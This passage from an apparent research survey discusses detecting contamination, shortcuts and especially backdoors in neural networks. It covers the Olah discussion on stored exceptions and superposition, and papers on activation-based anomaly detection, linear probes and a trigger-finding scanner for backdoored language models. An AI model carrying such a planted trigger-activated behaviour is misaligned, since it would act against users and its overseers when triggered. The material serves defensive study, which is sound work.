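A benchmark is contaminated if its questions and answers were also in the training data. A high score may then come from recall, and the usual remedy is to write new questions. Most geometric methods also need new material, such as the unseen images used to compare basins in diffusion models, but anyone with new questions and their answers can just measure accuracy. Geometry could still help if the new questions had no known answers, because several measures need no labels, or if someone wanted to find out which old questions had leaked. None of the geometric experiments described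 so far tested either use on a contaminated benchmark.

A shortcut is a pattern that gives the right answer in both training and test data for the wrong reason. If nearly all photographs of cows show grass, a network can recognize cows by the grass and get a high test score, then fail on a cow at the beach. A signature of memorization is unsuited to detecting shortcuts, because the network has learned a rule that holds for new examples from the same source. Many training examples share the shortcut, so a test based on average curvature would also class it with general structure.

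Cloud shape might be a better test. Chou and colleagues argue that low D and Ψ are consistent with a network relying on too few features, as it would if it had learned a shortcut. But their evidence comes from transfer to new classes, and they did not plant shortcuts and try to detect them. Someone who already suspects that a network recognizes cows by the grass around them can test it on cows at the beach, without measuring geometry. Geometry would be most useful for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of, but those are also the hardest to use as test cases.

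The strongest case for a geometric test involves single inputs. Held-out accuracy is an average, so it can't show whether a network handled one particular input by its usual method. For example, someone might have used the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. If no held-out example contains the trigger, accuracy looks normal no matter how many examples there are.

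### Stored special cases, anomalies and backdoors

In the online discussion of the toy-model paper, Chris Olah connected this problem with memorization. Jermyn's autoencoder had learned four features and also stored one repeated example as a hard-coded exception that is rarely active. A backdoor could likewise be one special-case feature in superposition with many harmless ones. If researchers could tell when a network uses a stored exception instead of its general features, they might be able to flag the input as suspicious.

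That autoencoder also shows the difficulty. Suppose its five corners form a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the centre. If the two features next to the stored example are both fully on, their vectors add up to one of length 2 cos 72° = 0.62 that points at the stored example's corner, so direction alone can't distinguish the stored example from an unusual combination of ordinary features. In this case we can still tell them apart by length, because no combination of the four features extends beyond 0.62 in that direction. In a real network with many features, there is no such simple check.

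Olah concluded that if superposition is widespread, detecting anomalies will require solving it, which means working out which features a hidden vector contains. He considered this perhaps the hardest problem in interpretability, so he doubted that anomaly detection would be much easier than understanding networks as a whole. He was very unsure about all of this.

Another researcher in the discussion disagreed, arguing that a detector has to reveal that some atypical feature is active but doesn't have to identify the feature or its direction. Ordinary training already finds weights that use features in superposition without anyone listing them. A similar process might learn a model of why the network behaves as it does on trusted data, then check whether the same explanation holds for a new input. Olah replied that anyone who can tell whether a feature is active could easily recover the full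 list of features, so the detector would have solved superposition anyway. The other researcher agreed that the detector must contain a solution in some form, but thought it could stay implicit and might be hard to extract.

The difference may not matter much for a practical test, because an alarm can be useful even if nobody can extract a list of features from the detector. It matters more for interpreting the alarm, because unusual inputs are often harmless, and a user who doesn't know which feature was active could find it hard to tell a backdoor from a rare but legitimate request.

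*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes detectors that learn the distribution of a model's activations on trusted prompts. Some use the activations directly, while others use features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that try to separate superposed features. Both kinds require data on which someone already trusts the model.

Backdoor detection has worked well in some controlled tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments on models that behave normally until a trigger appears. Linear probes detected imminent misbehaviour almost perfectly, even when the examples used to build them did not contain the trigger. The same paper describes a Microsoft scanner that gets a model to reproduce poisoned training examples it has memorized, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks possible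 triggers by their effects on the model's outputs and attention.

People can use the scanner without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner with a true rate of 20% would still raise no alarms on them about one time in 18.
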